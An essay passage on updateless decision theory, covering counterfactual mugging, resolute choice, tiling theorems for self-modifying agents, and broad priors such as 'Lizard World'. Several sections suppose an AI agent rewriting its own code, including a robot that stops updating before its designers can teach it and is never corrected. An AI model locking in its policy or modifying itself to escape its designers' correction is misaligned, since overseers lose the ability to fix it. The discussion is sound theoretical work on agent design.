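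The counterfactual mugging is a better case for resolute choice than the story of Ulysses, because you want money just as much after the toss as before and have only learned how the coin fell. The Sirens' song changes what Ulysses wants, so resolute choice is not much help to him.

Suppose you hear about Omega's game a day early, and a lawyer offers you, for $50, a contract that will force you to pay if the coin lands tails.

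| Chooser | Before the toss | After tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to pay and turns down the contract | Refuses | $0 |
| Sophisticated | Buys the contract | Pays | $4,900 |
| Sophisticated, with no contract on offer | Plans to refuse | Refuses | $0 |
| Resolute | Plans to pay and turns down the contract | Pays | $4,950 |

Only the naive chooser departs from its plan. With no contract on offer, the sophisticated chooser foresees that it will refuse, plans to refuse, and then refuses. As Kollin points out, it is dynamically consistent even though it does not pay. It can reject the first premise of the argument, because it doesn't count a plan as available if it knows it won't carry the plan out. Consistency only requires the plan and the act to match, which a sophisticated chooser achieves by adjusting the plan and a resolute chooser by adjusting the act.

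Consistency alone doesn't justify paying, so a defender needs a stronger requirement. The economist Peter Hammond proposed that an agent should be able to plan to follow whichever path looks best at the start. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he showed that only a full Bayesian, who maximizes expected utility and conditionalizes on what it learns, can do this in every decision tree. In an ordinary decision tree, chance events don't depend on what the agent would have done at points it never reaches. When a predictor creates such a dependence, a Bayesian who updates on everything fails Hammond's requirement, because the path that looks best before the toss includes paying after tails, which it then won't do. Hammond's requirement therefore supports updating in ordinary trees and keeping to the policy in the counterfactual mugging. A sophisticated chooser can still reject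 this requirement.

A sophisticated chooser can end up worse off this way even when nobody is predicting their choices. Suppose you would like to watch one episode of a series tonight. You would rather watch none than two, but you know that after the first you will want a second. If you are sophisticated and have no way to stop yourself, you watch nothing. You have been perfectly consistent, yet at every point in the evening you would rather watch one episode than none.

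In a well-known argument, Skyrms showed that if a sophisticated chooser plans to revise its probabilities in any way other than conditionalizing, someone can design a series of bets that it will accept and that will lose it money whatever happens. An updateless agent avoids this loss because it judges its whole plan by a single set of probabilities. If one plan pays less than another in every possible case, it also has a lower expected utility, so the agent won't choose it.

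A more basic objection to resolute choice is that it seems to require an agent to act against its own preferences because of a plan it once made. It is hard to see what it would mean to prefer one option, all things considered, and freely choose another. If you care about keeping your commitments, that concern should already be part of your preferences. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes the worry as a dilemma. Commitment seems redundant if the option you committed to is the best one anyway, and irrational if it isn't, since you then seem to have no good reason to choose it.

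The philosopher Michael Bratman answers that people achieve complex goals by making plans, and that planning only works if they feel some rational pressure to stick to a plan when nothing is wrong with it. In later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that this pressure may apply to the preferences themselves, so that the agent should come to prefer what it planned. An updateless agent already prefers to pay when Omega asks for $100, because it ranks whole policies and includes the payoff after heads. The objection assumes that an agent's preferences must take everything it has learned as given, an assumption that updateless decision theorists reject.

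Resolute and updateless agents also differ in whether they need to have made a commitment in the past. Kollin finds two ideas in McClennen's account of resoluteness: an ability to make commitments to oneself and a sensitivity to the wider context in which a choice occurs. If resoluteness is only the ability to make commitments, it gives you no reason to pay in Nesov's original problem, because you hear about the game after the toss and have never committed to paying. You would need a version of resoluteness in which you do what you *would have* resolved to do if you had thought about it in time. An agent that is resolute in that sense pays Omega and is hard to distinguish from an updateless one.

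Some philosophers reject the demand for consistency over time. On the time-slice view, which Brian Hedden has defended, what is rational for you to do depends only on your present state of mind. Your earlier self is much like another person, and its plans have no special authority over you. If this is right, the second premise of the argument from dynamic consistency is false.

On the time-slice view, dynamic consistency also can't justify Bayes' rule, so a time-slice theorist needs some direct link between present evidence and present belief instead. The view doesn't rule out updatelessness, because an updateless agent doesn't need to have chosen its policy in advance and so can follow its present standard without deferring to any earlier self. The view leaves open whether that standard is rational, which is the question raised by the argument from ex ante value.

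### Whether an agent would keep its own method

The argument from self-modification asks each method for its opinion of itself:

1. If an updateful agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would turn itself into an agent that pays.
2. An updateless agent would have no reason to rewrite itself.
3. If a method of choice recommends its own replacement and a rival method does not, we have reason to prefer the rival.

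The first premise follows from the payoffs. Becoming a payer before the toss is worth $4,950 to an updateful agent, so it would accept any rewrite that costs less, at least for future games. The sophisticated chooser in the table does something similar when it buys the contract. It never breaks a plan, but it would pay up to $4,950 to stop itself from choosing in its usual way.

Philosophers have studied this kind of failure by asking whether a decision theory is *self-recommending*. Richard Pettigrew defines a decision theory as self-recommending if it is one of the permissible choices when you use it to choose a decision theory. Kollin traces the idea through work by Skyrms, Christopher Meacham and Pettigrew, and has considered extending it to choices over time. He thinks sophisticated choice may well undermine itself, but that the answer for both sophisticated and resolute choice could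 depend on how one interprets them.

Moe's drug is a problem for the third premise. Ordinary decision theory recommends that Moe take the drug, and therefore that he stop using ordinary decision theory for a while. Few people would conclude that the drugged Moe has a better way to make decisions. Any method will recommend its own replacement if the reward for abandoning it is large enough.

Defenders reply by restricting the test to *fair* problems, in which an agent's results depend on what it does and would do, and not on how it arrives at its choices. Demski and colleagues say that it would be fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk in another direction, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++. Moe's problem is fair if a good enough actor could produce the same effect. Moe could pretend to take the drug, rave about the room and keep the safe shut whatever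 the robber did, and if he could carry out that policy sober, he would not need the drug.

With that restriction, self-recommendation is a demanding test. Causal decision theory fails it in Newcomb's problem, since before the prediction it would recommend becoming an agent that takes one box. But passing the test does not show that a method is good, since an agent that valued only obedience to a fixed rulebook would also have no wish to change, however bad the rules were. The argument can count against updateful choice, but a defender of updatelessness still needs an independent reason to think its standard is sensible. The second premise, that an updateless agent would choose not to change itself, also needs a proof.

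### The tiling theorems

A property of an agent tiles if the agent has no motive to change it in its later self, so that the property repeats over time like a tile across a floor. Researchers first studied this for agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so such an agent has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Stuart Armstrong noticed that the theorem doesn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues built on this to give what they believe are the first published tiling theorems for UDT, though they call their results mathematical sketches.

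Their simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. Some of the acts in a policy may be self-modifying, which means that they change how the agent will respond to other observations. Take such an act and replace it with a harmless imitation. A robot that would have rewired its own circuits now only pretends to use the soldering iron. Then write into the policy the responses that the real modification would have installed. Repeat this until no self-modifying acts are left. The result is the *effective policy*, eff(π), which looks the same from outside as the original. (Demski and colleagues assume that the procedure always ends, and in only one way.) Their fairness assumption is that only the effective policy matters:

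**Policy Fairness.** If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π* = π₁) = E(u | π* = π₂).

The proof takes a few lines. Let πₘ be any policy that includes self-modification. Its effective policy contains no self-modifying acts, so applying the procedure a second time changes nothing, and eff(eff(πₘ)) = eff(πₘ). This means that πₘ and eff(πₘ) have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness, they have the same expected utility:

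E(u | π* = πₘ) = E(u | π* = eff(πₘ))

So for every policy that involves self-modification, there is an equally good one that doesn't, and UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. (It could still do so out of indifference.)

Suppose that on the morning of Omega's visit, an agent can rewrite itself to pay when asked. The policy of rewriting itself is worth $4,950, and so is the policy of only pretending to rewrite itself and then paying when asked. An agent following UDT 1.1 can adopt the second policy, so it gains nothing from the rewrite. An updateful agent knows that it would otherwise refuse to pay when asked, so it needs the rewrite to get the $4,950.

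Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles everything in one calculation. Its later self has no decisions left to make, so its earlier self does not have to trust it. They want a theorem that respects what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff call the Vingean Principle, under which an agent must be able to trust its later self without being able to predict exactly what it will do. UDT 1.0 is a better candidate because it chooses each response separately and may be unsure what its other responses will be.

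UDT 1.0 can also fail to coordinate with itself, which would give it a reason to become UDT 1.1. The first theorem for UDT 1.0 rules this out by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each single act in that policy also looks at least as good to the agent as the act it would take. The two-button example violates this assumption. Pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but an agent that expects its other press to be red thinks that a single press of green is worse. Demski and colleagues admit that the proof depends almost entirely on this assumption. The agent trusts itself only because they assume that its own decisions look good to it, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

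Their second theorem for UDT 1.0 replaces this with assumptions that make the agent reason about its own method:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying act changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't install a further self-modifying act. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Modifying yourself is worth the same as pretending to, given that you would make the installed response anyway. |
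| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know which acts that will lead to. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later act that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair of acts, now and later. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later act to its own calculation as it would by fixing the best pair of acts now. |

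In the morning rewrite, Fine-Grained Fairness implies that rewriting yourself to pay is worth the same as pretending to rewrite yourself and being someone who pays. That pair of acts can't be worth more than the best pair available. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that you expect at least the value of the best pair if you leave the later act to whatever your calculation picks. Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure then imply that you will take this act when Omega asks. So you expect to do at least as well without the rewrite, even though you haven't yet worked out what you will do.

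Faith in Joint Argmax is the assumption that most troubles Demski and colleagues. The agent doesn't need to know which act its later calculation will choose, but it must already value that act as highly as it would if it knew. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A little self-doubt breaks the assumption. If you are only 90% sure in the morning that your later calculation will come out in favor of paying, leaving yourself alone is worth 0.9 × $4,950 = $4,455, while rewriting yourself is worth the full $4,950, so you rewrite yourself. The assumption also almost violates the Vingean Principle, which led Demski and colleagues to UDT 1.0.

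They also call the limits on self-modification severe, though they expect some to remain in any realistic theorem. An agent that learns from experience can't find out whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences. The proof also relies on expectations about the agent's own expectations, which are hard to define without contradiction.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed manuscript posted online, proposes to relax Faith in Joint Argmax by letting the agent undervalue its later choice by up to an amount ε. The agent may then prefer to rewrite itself, but by no more than ε. This step is sound, since the shortfall stays the same size through the rest of the argument. With 90% confidence in the morning, ε is $495. The manuscript also claims that ε shrinks towards zero on average as the agent learns. That claim depends on assumptions about how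 the agent learns and how its choices are related, and should count as a conjecture until other researchers have checked the proof.

All of these theorems are about the agent's own expectations. Policy Fairness requires the agent to *believe* that only its effective policy matters, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that wrongly expects to be punished for how it thinks. Demski suspects that ignorance would lead an agent with a poor enough prior to rewrite itself.

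Lukas Finnveden has raised a different doubt, which applies even if nobody rewards or punishes ways of thinking. An agent that judges acts partly by what they are evidence for may find that its later decision correlates with different things than its present one does. If so, it may not now want its later self to act on correlations that its present decision doesn't share.

Suppose that next year you and a partner will each choose whether to cooperate. Cooperating costs you $10, and your partner's cooperation is worth $100 to you. Your partner thinks much as you will think next year, so your choices will match 90% of the time. Under the prior, cooperating next year is worth 0.9 × $100 − $10 = $80, and defecting is worth 0.1 × $100 = $10, so UDT 1.0 will cooperate. Suppose also that you can rewrite yourself today to defect next year, and that today's decision is no evidence about your partner's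 choice. You expect your partner to cooperate with about 90% probability whatever you do today. Leaving yourself alone is therefore worth $80 and the rewrite is worth $90, so you rewrite yourself. This violates Fine-Grained Fairness, because defecting is worth $90 if you install it today but $10 if you choose it next year.

Demski replies that every tiling result needs assumptions, and that the useful question is when a theory tiles. One can exclude Finnveden's case by assuming that a later act has the same correlations as an earlier rewrite that forces the same act. Demski grants that this is a big assumption, but thinks we should expect a justification of UDT to need one of this kind. He sees the difference between rewriting yourself now and making the choice later as a difference in how you think, and such differences don't matter in a fair problem. If UDT fails to tile without the assumption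 but still picks a reasonable successor, he would count that as a success. He also finds it plausible that UDT will need a more general replacement.

Finnveden agrees that the assumption would defeat his counterexample, but he would not rely on it in practice. He compares a person deciding today whether to program an AI to take a certain action with the AI making the same decision a thousand years later, with vastly more computing power. The person's choice is probably correlated mostly with the choices of other humans, and the AI's with those of other very powerful AIs. If Finnveden is right about such cases, an updateless agent can also have a motive to rewrite itself. The argument from self-modification then favors updatelessness only where an early rewrite and a later choice are evidence for the same things.

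## Which moment's beliefs should set the policy

An updateful agent that could rewrite itself before Omega's toss would turn itself into one that pays. It doesn't follow that an agent that already knows the result of the toss should pay. An agent can honour every commitment it would have wanted to make before it learned anything, or it can keep what it has learned so far and stop updating from now on. Defenders of updatelessness often use the argument from self-modification to support honouring those earlier commitments, but it only supports ceasing to update from now on.

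### Changing your method on Wednesday

Suppose Omega plays its game with you twice, each time at Nesov's stakes of $100 and $10,000. You have known the rules since Sunday but haven't thought about them. Omega makes its first prediction and tosses the first coin on Monday, and on Tuesday you learn that the coin landed tails. On Wednesday you come across updateless decision theory and rewrite yourself to follow whatever policy is best by the beliefs you have that day. Omega makes its second prediction on Thursday and tosses the second coin on Friday. It lands tails too, and on Saturday Omega asks you for $100 for each toss.

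On Wednesday you are certain that Monday's coin landed tails, so a policy of paying for it is worth −$100. Friday's coin could still land either way, so a policy of paying for it is worth $4,950. If Wednesday's beliefs set your policy, you therefore refuse the first request and agree to the second, even though by Saturday you are equally sure of both results.

| Policy | Value by Sunday's beliefs | Value by Wednesday's beliefs |
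|---|---|---|
| Pay for both tosses | $9,900 | $4,850 |
| Pay for Friday's toss only | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Refuse both times | $0 | $0 |

An agent that honours the commitments it would have wanted on Sunday pays for both. An updateful agent choosing its successor on Wednesday has no reason to build that agent, because doing so would cost it $100 and gain it nothing.

Anthony DiGiovanni defends this pattern in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), where EDT is evidential decision theory. An updateful agent chooses the best act available to it. Once the coin has landed tails, refusing to pay is better than paying, but an agent that committed itself before the toss can no longer refuse. So the agent can consistently commit to paying when it hears of the game in time, and refuse when it finds itself "born into" the tails branch. DiGiovanni sees no motive for deciding as if he still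 occupied a standpoint he has left, since the world where the coin fell the other way doesn't exist. He admits that he can't show someone to be wrong who holds, as a basic principle, that decisions should be best by some earlier prior.

A defender of paying for Monday's toss needs a reason that doesn't depend on what the agent would now turn itself into. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, comes close to supplying one. Some philosophers excuse ordinary decision theory when it leads agents to predictable losses, on the ground that the agents would have done well had they been able to bind themselves. Meacham replies that a problem in which you can bind yourself is a different problem, and that doing well there is no defence of what the theory recommends here. The excuse would work if no rule could avoid the loss without binding, but he constructs one that can. His "cohesive"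 decision theory prescribes whatever the agent would have bound itself to at the start. It ranks each strategy s (his word for a policy) by

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w)

where ic gives the agent's initial probabilities for the possible worlds w on the supposition that it follows s, and iu gives its initial utilities. An agent with this theory needs no willpower and need not have made any plan. If its initial beliefs left Monday's coin open, it pays.

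Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial probabilities instead of its current ones. He thinks the complaint begs the question if "reasonable" just means what ordinary decision theory prescribes. In his view, the cohesive theory is justified to the extent that it gives the intuitively right answers. This supports the theory in cases where ordinary decision theory leads to disaster, but supports it less in Monday's toss, where many people find it intuitive to refuse. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* offers a gentler justification, which is that acting updatelessly is something like cooperating with your past self. If that is the reason to pay, it competes with your other reasons, and you might think you owe less to a past self who never asked you for anything.

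### Predictions that already exist

How an updateful agent rewrites itself also depends on whether it reasons causally or evidentially. Suppose Omega tosses the second coin on Friday as before but writes down its prediction on Monday, two days before you change your method. Let q be the probability that Omega predicted you will pay. A causal reasoner holds q fixed, since nothing it does on Wednesday can change the prediction. A policy of paying is then worth 0.5 × $10,000 × q − 0.5 × $100, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × $10,000 × q, so paying is worth $50 less whatever q is. An evidential reasoner treats its choice of policy as evidence about the prediction. If it is sure that Omega predicts correctly, it values paying at $4,950 and refusing at nothing, so it rewrites itself to pay.

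| Toss | Omega predicts on | Result known by Wednesday | Causal reasoner's successor | Evidential reasoner's successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Monday | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Monday | Monday | No | Refuses | Pays |
| Friday | Monday | No | Refuses | Pays |
| Friday | Thursday | No | Pays | Pays |

The causal reasoner changes how it responds only to predictions that Omega makes after the change, unless it thinks it may itself be Omega's simulation. Its successor has to know when each prediction was made before it can decide whether to pay, and that is an odd thing for a rational agent to care about. The evidential reasoner's successor needs to know only what its predecessor knew on Wednesday.

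Meacham illustrates the difference with an extreme version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor acts before the agent is born. Even a causal reasoner that could bind itself from its first moment would take both boxes and get $1,000. An evidential reasoner would bind itself to take one box and get $1 million. But if the evidential reasoner's first beliefs already settle what the boxes contain, it will take both, because at no time does it expect to gain by taking only one. For the same reason, Meacham doesn't count this result against evidential theory, though an agent that reasons from before its first beliefs would judge the case differently.

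### Building an agent that knows less than you do

Updateless decision theorists disagree about which moment's beliefs should set an agent's policy. Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of universal agents, reports in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that he talked to many of them for a week without finding an agreed answer. On the most demanding view, the policy should rest on beliefs from before the agent existed, in case somebody examined its code when deciding whether to create it. Those beliefs would include nothing about the universe except perhaps what can be known by pure reason.

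Wyeth objects to such agents from the standpoint of their designers, who want an agent that does well in the actual world and know a good deal about which world that is. An agent that is updateless from the start judges its policies by a prior that lacks this knowledge, so it will give up value in the actual world for gains in worlds that its designers know are not actual. Wyeth concludes that the agent should learn at least what its designers know before it stops updating.

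Suppose the designers switch on a robot on Wednesday. They know that Monday's coin landed tails, but the robot's prior gives heads a probability of one half. Omega asks the robot for $100. If the robot was updateless from the moment they switched it on, it pays, because its prior values that policy at $4,950. The designers can see that it has wasted $100. If they had told it about Monday's coin before it stopped updating, it would have refused to pay for that coin but would still have paid for one tossed on Friday.

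With a very broad prior, such as one that gives some weight to every world a computer program could generate, the robot might have to make sacrifices for the sake of a great many worlds. Wyeth calls these sacrifices a tax, though he allows that the opportunity to make them may seldom arise. He also thinks that real life contains essentially no problems like Newcomb's. Even so, the robot could make a sacrifice here, where nobody is predicting it, because it gives some weight to another world where a being predicts and rewards it. The size of these sacrifices would depend on the prior, and Wyeth offers no estimate.

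He asks why anyone should build updateful agents if they would stop updating as soon as they could. He answers that the agent's wish to stop reflects its own early beliefs, whereas the designers should judge by their own. He thinks someone who lives in one world should not aim for an ideal that does well on average across all possible worlds. He adds that agents which fix their policies too early are unlikely to become powerful. If one did become powerful because of a lucky prior, he would call it a failure of alignment, since it would never revise that prior in response to evidence and its designers would suffer as a result.

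This is a good objection to building an agent with an ignorant prior, but a weaker one to updatelessness as such. If the designers could copy all their present beliefs into the robot, they would most like it to follow the policy that is best by those beliefs, and a robot that was updateless from its first moment would follow that policy. The period of learning that Wyeth recommends is a way to get the designers' knowledge into the robot. Once the robot has that knowledge, the designers too would want it to stop updating.

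The answer also assumes that the designers are right to update. Suppose that after heads on Monday, Omega would have given the *designers* $10,000 if it had predicted that they would build a robot that pays. Designers who keep Sunday's commitments will build that robot, though they know the coin landed tails. Under Wyeth's premise that we care only about this universe, they shouldn't build it, but an updateless designer would reject that premise. Wyeth replies that the robot would serve such designers only if its prior nearly matched theirs, which he thinks unlikely unless there is a single objectively correct prior.

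The robot may not cooperate with the plan either. Suppose it begins as an updateful evidential reasoner that can rewrite its own code, and on its first morning it doesn't know how Monday's coin landed. If it stops updating at once, it expects $4,950 from Omega's game. If it waits for the designers to tell it the result, it expects nothing, because it will refuse to pay after tails and Omega will have predicted this. So it stops updating before anyone can teach it anything. On LessWrong, "Son of EDT" is a nickname for whatever an evidential agent would turn itself into. Wyeth warns that an agent free to modify itself might start doing so at the moment of its creation, when it knows next to nothing.

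Wyeth suggests keeping the agent unable to modify itself until it knows roughly what we know. Alternatively, the designers could give it a prior that makes early changes look unattractive, or build it to trust only them to change its code. An agent kept unable to modify itself doesn't tile, in the sense of the theorems described earlier, because it would change its method if it could. Wyeth accepts this as a stage in an agent's development. His reply to the counter-question therefore works only if the designers can keep the agent from acting on its own early preferences.

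For humans he recommends something milder. Someone who wants to become updateless and has not already settled the matter should use reasonably recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know now. He thinks we should be glad that we could not rewrite ourselves as children. He also warns that people can't bind themselves for certain, so anyone who adopts a policy must allow for being tempted to abandon it later.

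### Looking for a starting point that isn't arbitrary

"Everything you know now" refers to a different set of beliefs every day. In the discussion under DiGiovanni's post, Wei Dai describes someone who is unsure about updatelessness and resolves that, if he ever accepts it, he will judge policies by the beliefs he holds today. Once he accepts it, he might reflect that his 15-year-old self would have made the same resolution about the beliefs he held then, had he known about updatelessness. He might then wonder why he shouldn't correct this historical accident and act on the beliefs he held at 15.

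DiGiovanni replies that there is nothing to correct, because although a hypothetical predecessor might have preferred another plan, he doesn't share that predecessor's perspective. Another commenter makes a similar point by asking Dai whether he would let his ten-year-old self lock in his future conduct. In the comment that introduces the 15-year-old, Dai also points out that people don't run a decision theory with a definite algorithm and utility function, so they can't settle the matter by checking what their theory recommends. DiGiovanni agrees but sees no conflict with his own view.

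Which moment's beliefs should set the policy depends on why you want to be updateless. If you want the gains you expect from it, it is natural to start with your beliefs at the moment you understand the issue, because you couldn't have acted on that reason earlier. But if you think a rational act just is one that belongs to the best policy under a prior, that moment looks arbitrary. Two people with identical evidence would respond differently to a coin toss on Monday because one read about decision theory on Sunday and the other on Wednesday.

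Another candidate is the moment of design, or a time shortly afterwards when the agent knows the basic facts about its universe. Wyeth asks why an agent that can start at that point would not make its commitments then. No new agent can think through every commitment it might want, so it has to recognize most of them later and honour them retroactively. Choosing this date makes sense for an artificial agent because somebody chooses its design in the light of what they know. People have no designer, and an infant's beliefs are no use for ranking policies.

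Philosophers have a notion that avoids dates altogether. An ur-prior, as Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, defines it, is a probability function *up* from which you can recover what an agent should believe at any time by conditioning on its total evidence E:

cr(·) = up(· | E)

An agent can set its current probabilities by conditioning a fixed ur-prior on everything it has learned. This rule has advantages even outside problems involving Omega. Suppose you botch an update on Monday and then learn something new on Tuesday. You carry the mistake forward if you conditionalize Monday's faulty probabilities on Tuesday's news, but you correct it if you condition your ur-prior on everything you have learned. So an updateful agent may already have a use for a fixed function that belongs to no particular moment, and an updateless agent could judge its policies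 by the same function.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham prefers this reading of "initial probabilities" to the literal one because he finds it arbitrary to privilege an agent's first beliefs over, say, its last ones. A related option, which he credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is to use the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. For agents that aren't sure what their initial probabilities were, Meacham gives a version that averages over what they might have been and uses the agent's current utilities instead of its initial ones. The choice of utilities matters for people because their values change along with their beliefs. Someone could judge a policy by what they knew at 15 and still weigh its outcomes by what they care about now.

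But philosophers mean several things by "ur-prior". On one reading, it is any function that yields the right beliefs once you condition on the evidence. This definition is not enough to determine a policy. Two ur-priors that differ only in how likely they make No-mega, the being that rewards refusers, yield the same beliefs as soon as the box opens and Omega appears, so an updateful agent never has to choose between them. But an updateless agent may pay under one and refuse under the other, as the earlier example showed.

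On another reading, the ur-prior is what an agent should believe if it had no evidence. This fixes a policy if there is exactly one reasonable set of probabilities to have without evidence. Objective Bayesians think there is, while subjective Bayesians think different agents can have different ones. Even if the objective Bayesians are right, an agent that starts from no evidence is ignorant about its universe in exactly the way that worried Wyeth.

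### Updating on your own existence

An agent with no evidence does not know that it exists. Benja Fallenstein has considered whether an agent can safely update on its own existence. In his example, Omega tells you that it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Now it asks you to pay. You and everyone you know have always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever had reason to expect to gain from becoming someone who pays. Fallenstein at first concluded that you should refuse, as the argument from self-modification suggests.

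Fallenstein later changed sides, partly after considering merely possible people. If the sky had turned green, you would never have existed, but Omega might still have worked out what you would do and acted on it. The possible people who grow up under a green sky reason as you do. If you may argue "I have experiences, so I exist, so I can ignore the other branch", they may argue the same way in a world where they don't exist and a predictor is still acting on their answer. No one can restrict the argument to actual people. Fallenstein doesn't claim that unreal people have such experiences, only that we shouldn't rule this out. Readers who are certain that they exist may still ask why they should accept a worse outcome because of mistakes made by people who don't.

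In Fallenstein's other example, which involves no such people, you wake in the year 2100 and Omega hands you a box with a button that will hurt you if you press it. Omega offers the button only if humanity has flourished and it predicted that you would press, or if humanity has died out and it predicted that you wouldn't. Suppose the two fates were equally likely, Omega predicts correctly 99% of the time, a flourishing humanity is worth 1,000 units to you, and the pain of pressing is as bad as losing one unit.

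An evidential reasoner that updates on being offered the button will press it. If it presses, the probability that humanity has flourished is 99%, so pressing is worth 990 − 1 = 989, where the 1 is the harm it does to itself. If it doesn't press, the probability is 1%, which is worth 10. But pressing doesn't help humanity. Before the offer, the probability that humanity flourished was 50% under either policy, and so was the probability of being offered the button. The policy affects only which of the two worlds Omega offers the button in. A policy of pressing is therefore worth 499.5, while a policy of leaving the button alone is worth 500.

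This is a strong case against one way of updating. But a causal reasoner can update on the offer and still not press the button, because it treats humanity's fate as fixed, so the problem comes from combining the update with evidential choice. DiGiovanni makes the same point about similar objections, and he denies that we should adjust our beliefs about the world to suit our decision theory.

Fallenstein also tests a different interpretation of updating, on which you keep your prior but don't care what happens in worlds that don't contain the version of you making the decision. If those worlds count for zero, pressing is worth half of 989 and not pressing is worth half of 10, so you still press. Unlike ordinary decision theory, the proposal also makes the zero point of the utility scale matter. If you could decide whether Omega creates you, you would choose to exist exactly when the resulting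 world was worth more than zero, and adding a constant to all your utilities could reverse that choice.

Dai has suggested that you might care less about worlds you are not in, but still care about them somewhat. He imagines a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $100 after tails and would have paid you $101 after heads if you were someone who pays after tails. A fully updateless agent pays, for an expected gain of 50 cents. Suppose instead that after tails you give the other branch a weight w between 0 and 1. You pay if w × $101 is more than $100, so w has to be above about 99%. At Nesov's stakes, any weight above 1% is enough. This would explain why someone might pay when the prize in the other branch is much larger than the payment, but refuse when it is only a dollar larger.

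However, the weight changes when you learn how the coin landed, so your earlier and later judgements conflict again. Suppose the weight falls to one half and the prize is $150. Before the toss you care about both branches equally, so a policy of paying is worth $25. After tails, the prize counts for only $75, and you refuse to give up $100 for it. If you hear of the game in advance, you will still want to bind yourself to pay.

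## Broad priors and the failure to learn

Wyeth's advice was to let an agent learn about its world before it stops updating. But an agent can learn only about possibilities its prior gives some weight. If its designers don't know what it will encounter, they need to give it a *broad* prior, one that spreads its probability over many worlds, so that it can learn from experience which one it is in. Abram Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that an updateless agent with a prior this broad may learn which world it is in and still never act on that knowledge.

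### How an agent comes to know its problem

Decision theorists usually assume that an agent's prior matches the problem they describe. If Omega's coin is fair, for example, the agent gives heads a probability of one half. An agent might have such a prior if somebody created it a moment before Omega arrived. A more realistic agent has existed for some time and has gathered evidence that Omega exists, tells the truth and predicts well. People who describe these problems often add that Omega has been doing this for years and has never been wrong. That detail doesn't change the calculation, but Demski thinks it matters because it explains how an agent could have learned which problem it faces.

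Evidence of this kind is enough for an updateful agent. An updateless agent also needs a prior that contains nothing else that would sway its choice. No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, would sway it, because the agent still takes No-mega into account after learning that the box holds Omega. Demski doubts that a broad prior would be free of such beings. The Solomonoff prior, a standard broad prior, gives some weight to every world a computer program could generate, and more weight to worlds with shorter programs. Many of those worlds are very strange, and in some of them the agent's rewards depend on what it would do in ours.

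### Lizard World

Demski imagines a world of lizards who value updateful behavior for its own sake. They give a reward, L, to any agent whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory. (They have to make an exception for their own offer, since an agent that gives something up on Earth to earn a reward in another world is acting updatelessly.)

Suppose an agent's prior gives probability one half to Lizard World and one half to Earth, where Omega will play its usual game.

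| Policy for Earth | If the agent is on Earth (½) | If it is in Lizard World (½) | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega after tails | $4,950 | $0 | $2,475 |
| Refuse | $0 | L | L/2 |

The agent refuses whenever L exceeds $4,950. At $6,000, for example, refusing is worth $3,000 and paying is worth $2,475.

Suppose the agent lives on Earth for thirty years, and its observations, taken together, are a million times as probable on Earth as in Lizard World. An updateful agent would lower its probability for Lizard World from one half to about one in a million. The updateless agent would accept bets at the same odds, so in one sense it has learned where it is. But it still refuses Omega. The lizards reward agents in Lizard World for what they would do on Earth, so no amount of evidence changes the one half in the table.

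Even odds on Lizard World are unrealistic, but a lower probability only raises the reward needed to make the agent refuse. If the prior gives Lizard World a probability p, the agent refuses when L is more than $4,950 × (1 − p)/p. That threshold is $490,050 at 1% and about $4.95 billion at one in a million. A prior that covers every computable world will include some with enormous rewards, and whether they matter depends on how quickly their probability falls as the rewards grow. Limiting the agent's utility would also help. If no outcome can be worth more than $1 million to the agent, Lizard World can change the agent's answer to Omega only if its prior probability is at least about 0.5%.

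The lizards could equally reward agents for going without an umbrella on Earth or turning down medicine, so their rewards could also affect ordinary choices that involve no predictor on Earth. Demski concludes that an updateless agent with a broad prior will probably obey random orders from imaginary lizards. He also thinks this weakens the usual case for updatelessness, which is that UDT solves problems like the counterfactual mugging. An agent has to learn that it faces such a problem, and UDT does not by default act on what the agent learns.

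### Whether updateful agents have the same trouble

Wei Dai asked in the comments whether this is a special problem for UDT. A Bayesian who updates on everything might give a high probability to a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples. Suppose the prior gives this god a probability of 1%, the reward is worth $1 million, and a lifetime of apples is worth $5,000. Abstaining then has an expected value of $10,000, so the Bayesian never eats an apple. Dai expects a reasonable prior to solve both problems by giving such beings very little weight. He thinks choosing that prior is a task for philosophy, not something an agent learns.

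Demski agrees that the two cases are alike but thinks UDT has the worse problem. A hypothesis about a rewarding god also predicts what the agent will observe, and an updateful agent gives it less weight when those predictions fail. A preference for simple hypotheses may keep its weight low from the start. Designers can also correct an updateful agent's estimates of how good its acts are. Failed predictions and corrected estimates do little against the lizards, because they don't change the prior probability of Lizard World. A preference for simple hypotheses may not help much either, because Lizard World isn't necessarily complicated. If the lizards reward behavior in many worlds, a description of them doesn't have to single out Earth.

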